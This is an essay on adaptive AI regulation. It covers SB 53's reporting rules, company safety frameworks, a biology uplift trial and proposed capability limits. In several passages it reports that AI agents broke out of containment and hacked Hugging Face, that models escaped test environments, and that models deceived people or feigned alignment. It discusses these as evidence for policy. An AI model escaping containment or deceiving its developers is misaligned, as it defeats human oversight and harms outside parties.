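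The example also shows why people who disagree about AI risk might agree on a reporting rule. Let p be the probability that the risk is serious. If p is below one-third, waiting is the best choice without information, and perfect early information is worth 40p because it prevents a costly mistake. If p is higher, acting is the best choice, and the information is worth 20(1 − p) because it may show that the expense is unnecessary. A rule that costs 2 is therefore worthwhile for anyone who puts p between 5% and 90%.

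*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a similar choice for companies, which can deploy AI fully, wait, or run a pilot at limited cost. A company that waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about its own organisation. Like a pilot, process regulation is a limited expense before a larger commitment, but a reporting rule does not test a ban the way a pilot tests full deployment.

### Burden and regulatory creep

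One objection is that 15 requirements would burden developers too much. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules usually cost far less than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already committed to the most demanding practices, such as risk assessments and staged deployment.

This is a good answer for the largest developers, but it does not help a smaller company that has made no such commitment and has no staff to write the reports. Staged deployment is also not one of the 15 objectives. The more companies already do, the less a rule adds. A rule would mainly make these practices more reliable, since, as Hiscott points out, large technology companies have failed to keep voluntary safety agreements in the past. Although the cost of a registration form may be negligible, the cost of the whole list is not, and governments bear some of it. Bommasani and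 colleagues cite an estimate that the U.S. cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years on mandatory incident reports, though they think the benefits are likely to be far greater.

Other critics fear that the reports will lead to heavier regulation or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues admit that regulation and liability do gradually expand and can harm companies. But they reply that lawmakers would still have to weigh the evidence and decide, and that a democratic society should not need protection from information about what it consumes.

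The reply is right that reports do not compel anyone to regulate. In the constructed example, however, early evidence is valuable only because someone may act on it. Customers or the developers themselves might respond without a new law, but supporters of reporting rules cannot promise that substantive rules will never follow. Hiscott comes close to promising this when she says that process rules are unlikely to lead to substantive ones, since lawmakers would have to add a different type of regulation. A better defence is that regulation will probably be better if it is based on reports rather than guesses. The critics are still right that incident reports record harms and not benefits. They also have a point about comparing documents in court, because if a company could lose a case for taking weaker precautions than its rivals, the rule would in practice regulate its conduct.

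### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess the origin of three similar-sounding statements that call for more evidence before action. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and one from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against climate action. They also object that the September 2024 article did not disclose the business ties of five of its 17 authors, including a vice president of Meta and the co-founders of several AI companies.

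The similarity shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that any given demand is wrong, because an honest sceptic would use the same words. The tobacco companies were dishonest because of what they already knew. As Bommasani and colleagues recount in the California report, the companies' own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements that stressed the uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers likewise modelled global warming fairly accurately while the company called such projections speculative. The comparison therefore strongly supports rules that make companies disclose what they know and let outsiders check it, but it gives much less support to restricting a product when nobody has the evidence.

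Both cases also come from industries whose products turned out to be harmful. A fair test of how often a demand for evidence is a delaying tactic would include false alarms. AI companies may not have the same motives as those industries. Bommasani and colleagues say explicitly that they do not assume the motives are the same, and some commenters on their draft thought AI companies had been more cooperative, since many publish safety reports and frameworks. Readers were entitled to know about the undisclosed business ties and to read the article more critically because of them, but the ties do not make its argument wrong, and 12 other people also signed the article.

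### Where the two sides came together

Fei-Fei Li, a co-author of the September 2024 article, led the California report with Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. They published it on 17 June 2025. The report takes no position on any bill, but its view is much closer to that of Casper and colleagues than the 2024 article's was. It counts predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, on the ground that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great harm. It also takes up the "evidence dilemma" described in an international scientific report on AI safety: governments that act early on weak evidence may adopt useless measures, and those that wait may find it is too late to act.

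Bommasani and colleagues propose policies that would generate the missing evidence, including more public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. They show how much is missing with a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on transparency. The average score was 34% for training data, 31% for how developers reduce risks, and 15% for the effects of their models in use.

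They also recommend a government system for reporting adverse events, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It would start with a narrow list of harms, so that trivial reports didn't bury important ones, and the agency would revise the list as it learned from the reports. They warn that companies and users may not report much, because compliance has been low even where reporting was mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They would use computing power thresholds only as a first filter, and let regulators replace computing power with another measure as the technology changes. California enacted a reporting law, SB 53, later that year.

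In July all 17 people who wrote the September 2024 article published a revised position in *Science* with Chayes, Cuéllar and Scott Singer. In *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), an interview by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Bommasani described the paper's main idea as using policy to produce evidence faster, so that a lack of evidence does not paralyse governments. The *Science* paper accepts the evidence dilemma and cites tobacco and fossil fuels as cases where industries exploited uncertainty. It drops the earlier article's call for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal policy". It also lists outside roles for many of its authors, including three of the five whose ties Casper and colleagues had criticised.

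The *Science* paper still calls for research to concentrate on marginal risk and still favours if-then protocols. The two sides also differ over testing. The *Science* paper would require major companies to disclose more about their safety practices, but would only give them incentives to test models before release, including with outside testers. Casper and colleagues would let governments require both internal and independent assessments.

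Under incentives alone, a company that expects bad results can decline the test. A duty to test might achieve little at first, however, because there are few standards for outside evaluations and testers often cannot get enough access. Legal protection for independent researchers depends less on the companies' goodwill and could begin before those standards exist.

### Better observation or an experiment

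Process regulation of this kind counts as active adaptive management if "active" describes any policy chosen partly for the information it will yield. Under a stricter definition, closer to Walters and Holling's, the manager must vary the policy to distinguish between rival models, and hardly any of the 15 objectives does this.

Most of them improve observation. Registration and computing records show what exists, and risk assessments show what a model can do. Documents about security or shutdown procedures describe precautions without showing whether they work. Incident reports are better evidence of that, since a serious incident may expose a safeguard that failed. But the effect of a safeguard can be hard to isolate, as it was with the Canadian hatcheries. If all developers adopt one at about the same time and incidents then fall, the cause could be the safeguard, a change in the models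 or a change in how people use them.

The differences among the seven jurisdictions make a poor experiment, because the same developers operate in many of them and the jurisdictions differ in many ways besides their AI rules.

A strictly active version would vary the rule on purpose. For example, a government could draw lots each year to decide which new models receive a thorough independent assessment on top of the developer's own. If the outside assessors kept finding serious flaws that developers had missed or left out, that would count against the hypothesis that self-assessment is enough. The small number of leading developers would limit the precision of the results. The risk would be low, though, because the experiment would only add scrutiny. An AI institute, the first item on Casper and colleagues' list, could run it.

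The *Science* paper comes closest to proposing that policy be tested when it urges the U.S. government to use a 2019 law that requires federal agencies to evaluate whether their programmes work. An agency that applied this requirement to its own AI rules, and revised them when they failed, would be practising passive adaptive management.

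## 2025 and 2026: reporting laws and company triggers in use

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law requires developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but it doesn't ban unreasonably risky releases or require outside audits. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say SB 53 is meant to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence for later policies. They are not neutral about this approach, because Scott Singer and Cuéllar helped write the California report that first outlined it. Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic.

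### Where SB 53's loop stops

The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts the heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), information travels as follows:

| Information | Recipient | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer's safety framework, and a report on each new model | The public | Nothing |
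| Summaries of catastrophic risks from a large developer's internal use of its models | Office of Emergency Services | Keep them confidential |
| Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Review them and, from 2027, send lawmakers and the governor an anonymised yearly summary |
| Warnings from employees who work on these risks | Attorney general, among others | From 2027, send lawmakers and the governor an anonymised yearly summary |

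By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must also assess recent evidence and advise lawmakers on whether to update three definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. Lawmakers don't have to act on the advice. The law doesn't require anyone to reconsider what counts as an incident or assess whether the companies' precautions work. The version of the bill that the California Assembly analysed in July 2025 would have let the attorney general update a key definition and required yearly outside audits from 2030, but both provisions were later dropped.

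SB 53 therefore sets up monitoring and advice to lawmakers, but it becomes passive adaptive management only if they choose to revise the rules based on what they receive.

The law places more requirements on the companies' own rules. A large developer must describe how it sets its thresholds and how it updates its framework, including any criteria that trigger an update. It must also comply with its framework or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. It can still amend a commitment it finds inconvenient, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

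### The incident that did not count

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- access to a model's weights without permission, if it results in death or injury;
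- harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury;
- deception by a model to escape its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

An intrusion that injures nobody and does moderate damage is very unlikely to qualify as an incident except under the last category. The law therefore mostly yields evidence after harm has occurred, when it is least useful, and leaves out near misses that could warn of harm. The Department of Technology must review three of the law's definitions, but the definition of an incident is not one of them.

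California started to revise its rules outside the channels provided in the law. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). On 18 September, Newsom ordered new safety rules and revived the "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Two months later, a state agency advised by four outside experts recommended state standards for all AI companies, independent testing at every stage, wider incident reporting, and powers to shut models down in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These recommendations are not law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited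 weaknesses on outside platforms.

All this happened before the first yearly reports under SB 53 were due. Politicians can evidently learn faster than the statute requires when an incident is dramatic enough. They are less likely to respond to a slow rise in minor failures, which a yearly summary is good at showing.

The state also has few ways to check what companies tell it. Singer and colleagues call the approach "trust but verify" and say that it empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the law supports the objection, since it gives the Office of Emergency Services reports to review but no power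 to inspect. Outsiders can notice a missing document much more easily than a weak assessment. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that, according to the watchdog group the Midas Project, OpenAI released its Astra models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control.

Two newly signed laws may help. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813 requires the state to certify independent verifiers by January 2028. But independence will be difficult. To investigate the Hugging Face hack, METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as the attackers, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

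### Why companies moved their triggers

Companies have meanwhile revised their if-then commitments and added conditions to several promises to delay. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced that commitment with a narrower promise to delay if Anthropic both leads the field and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also introduced regular public risk reports.

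Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests had neither shown that some models were dangerous nor ruled it out. One company acting alone might be unable to build the safeguards planned for more capable models. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. None of the stated reasons was a finding that the dangers were smaller than Anthropic had thought.

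OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to remain more protective than the rival. This resembles the escape clause Karnofsky had suggested for early commitments. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That September it tightened the framework by adding reviews before some large internal deployments and a threshold for harmful manipulation. It attributed the changes to experience with earlier versions and work with outside experts.

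As Karnofsky had hoped, the companies learned from releasing commitments early, mostly about which promises they could keep and which tests gave clear results. But because of the conditional clauses, one careless developer could weaken the commitments of several others.

### The pause of September 2026

OpenAI paused training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, the strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

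The pause looks improvised. The 2025 framework included a capability level that would trigger a halt in development, but OpenAI said it stopped because containment had failed. The company was also changing its rules at the time. *Axios* had reported on 18 August that OpenAI would rewrite them and pause some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks.

OpenAI acted on a belief about its containment, found that the belief was wrong, and changed its practice. This amounts to passive adaptive management, even if the response was improvised. A rule written beforehand would have added a condition for restarting. Without one, outsiders cannot easily judge whether eleven days was long enough.

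Some critics think that companies should have stopped much earlier. They argue that if-then commitments written in 2020 might well have required a pause if a model deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, and development has continued. The critics want companies to act as if they had made those commitments, and to pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies put them in place. They think companies should stop if a model looks potentially dangerous, whether or not it has strictly crossed a line.

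One reply is that nobody made these promises, and that anyone can pick out in hindsight the milestones that models have passed. A better reply is that a tripwire is a guess about what comes shortly before danger. If models pass it and no danger follows, the guess may have been wrong, and an adaptive manager should revise it. But this reply requires evidence that the guess was wrong, and the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence. If a company moves each threshold when its models reach it, without showing that the threshold was wrong, it has learned nothing about the risk.

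### A sound trial of old models

Researchers have tried to get that evidence for biological weapons. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, came close to the second test on Karnofsky's ladder, which gives novices safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

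In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The secondary results leaned towards the AI group, which did better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

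The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but so few people in either group finished that it is poor evidence about smaller effects. It also suggests that high scores on written biology tests overstated how much practical help the models gave. Findings like this should change where tripwires are set.

However, the leading companies had released newer models by the time the results appeared in February 2026, and they have released more since. A regulator who relied on the main result in December 2026 would be basing rules on outdated models. Running the trial continuously and switching to the newest models each quarter would shorten the lag but make the results less precise. With 150 participants a year, each group would have about 19 people per quarter, far too few to study an outcome that only one person in 20 achieves. The researchers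 would have to rely on progress through the intermediate steps and pool results across quarters.

### A limit for every company

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. This if-then commitment would bind competitors as well, so it addresses the reason companies have given for weakening their separate promises.

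Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words or word fragments in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice among 20 equally likely words, so a lower number means better prediction.

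Kaplan replied four days later in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. This training can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

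Kaplan's objection applies only to the measure, not to the idea of a shared limit. A varied set of tests, some of them secret, would be harder to game, but companies would have to agree on the tests and on who runs them.

### Fixed triggers or discretion

The problems with SB 53's incident threshold and with perplexity might suggest that triggers shouldn't be fixed in advance. Noam Kolt and his co-authors lean toward this view in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. Most frameworks don't specify what information would change them, but Kolt and his co-authors don't think this is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every contingency. Open-ended standards would let regulators respond to surprises and act on incomplete evidence, for example by tightening a safety standard when interim red-team results look bad.

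They argue for acting early because some harms compound as they spread, while the losses from a precaution usually grow at a steady rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restriction causes losses of 5 a month and that conclusive evidence is six months away. If the risk is real, the damage is 1 in the first month and doubles each month after that, so waiting causes total damage of 63. Restricting now causes losses of 30 over the same period, so it is worthwhile if the probability that the risk is real exceeds 48%. If the evidence is nine months away, the damage is 511 and the losses are 45, so the required probability falls to 9%. If the damage were instead a steady 10 a month, the required probability would be 50% however long the wait. The argument therefore depends on whether a particular AI risk compounds, which Kolt and his co-authors leave to future work.

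The managers of Canada's salmon hatcheries had wide discretion and used it to explain away bad results. A regulator with an open standard can always find a reason to wait, just as a company can. The better compromise is to set the date of a review and the question it must answer in advance, but leave the answer open. SB 53 does this with its yearly review, but the review covers too little.

Bullock (2026) makes the case for waiting while preparing to act, summarising an essay he wrote with Christoph Winter on what they call "radical optionality". They want governments to avoid restrictive rules for now and build the ability to regulate later, through reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, better hiring and independent evaluation. Bullock thinks the argument is overwhelmingly strong for anyone who sees even a small chance of transformative AI. It is strong for the less burdensome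 measures, for the same reasons that favour process regulation. But the ability to regulate is only useful if governments use it in time, and Bullock concedes that people may disagree about when that is. He also takes seriously the libertarian fear that governments able to regulate will do so unnecessarily. California's experience suggests a different worry, because the state had built a reporting system and found after the incidents that it also wanted the authority to shut a model down.

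A George Washington University paper, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies but treats extreme risks and companies' reactions to rules as separate problems. Regulators cannot learn about a catastrophe by trial and error, so the paper says they should specify what could happen and work through scenarios in advance. Scenarios help people imagine a disaster but cannot show how likely it is. Because companies react to rules, for example by circumventing them, the paper also advises regulators to prepare to cope with harm as well as prevent it.

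### Whether governments could experiment

Companies' reactions are one of several obstacles to active experiments on AI policy. Experiments work best with many similar, independent units, and only a few companies develop the most advanced models. Suppose a government randomly chose three of six developers for a new rule, and all three then did better than the others. The probability of that happening by luck would still be one in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three developers from six. Walters and Holling would not insist on a significance test, but with so few companies it would also be hard to tell the rule's effect from a difference in staff or management. The developers share techniques and face the same attackers, so one event can affect them all. It would also be wrong to withhold protections against biological weapons from half of the developers for an experiment.

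Comparing jurisdictions is a poor substitute for an experiment because the same developers operate in many of them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, calls the U.S. states laboratories of democracy that are trying a variety of approaches, but that variety is shrinking. New York passed a frontier AI law in December 2025 and had amended it by March 2026 to match California's closely, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois has enacted a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two. Uniform rules are easier for companies to follow, but they remove the differences that would show which rule works better.

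Staggered start dates are more promising. If California adopts mandatory independent testing, it could extend the requirement to two more developers every six months, in random order. An improvement that followed each start date would be hard to attribute to a general change in AI. The same design might have settled the argument about the hatcheries. Developers with late dates would probably prepare early, which would make the comparison less clear, and the public would wait longer for some of the protection. The design therefore suits rules about testing and disclosure better than urgent safeguards.

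The state can also experiment on its own decisions, which far outnumber the companies. If it began collecting reports of near misses, staff would have to dismiss most of them quickly and would get some wrong. The state could pick 30 of the dismissed reports at random each year and investigate them fully. If one in ten dismissed reports was serious, the chance of finding none among the 30 would be only about 4%. The trial would put nobody at additional risk, and the state could change its criteria the following year.
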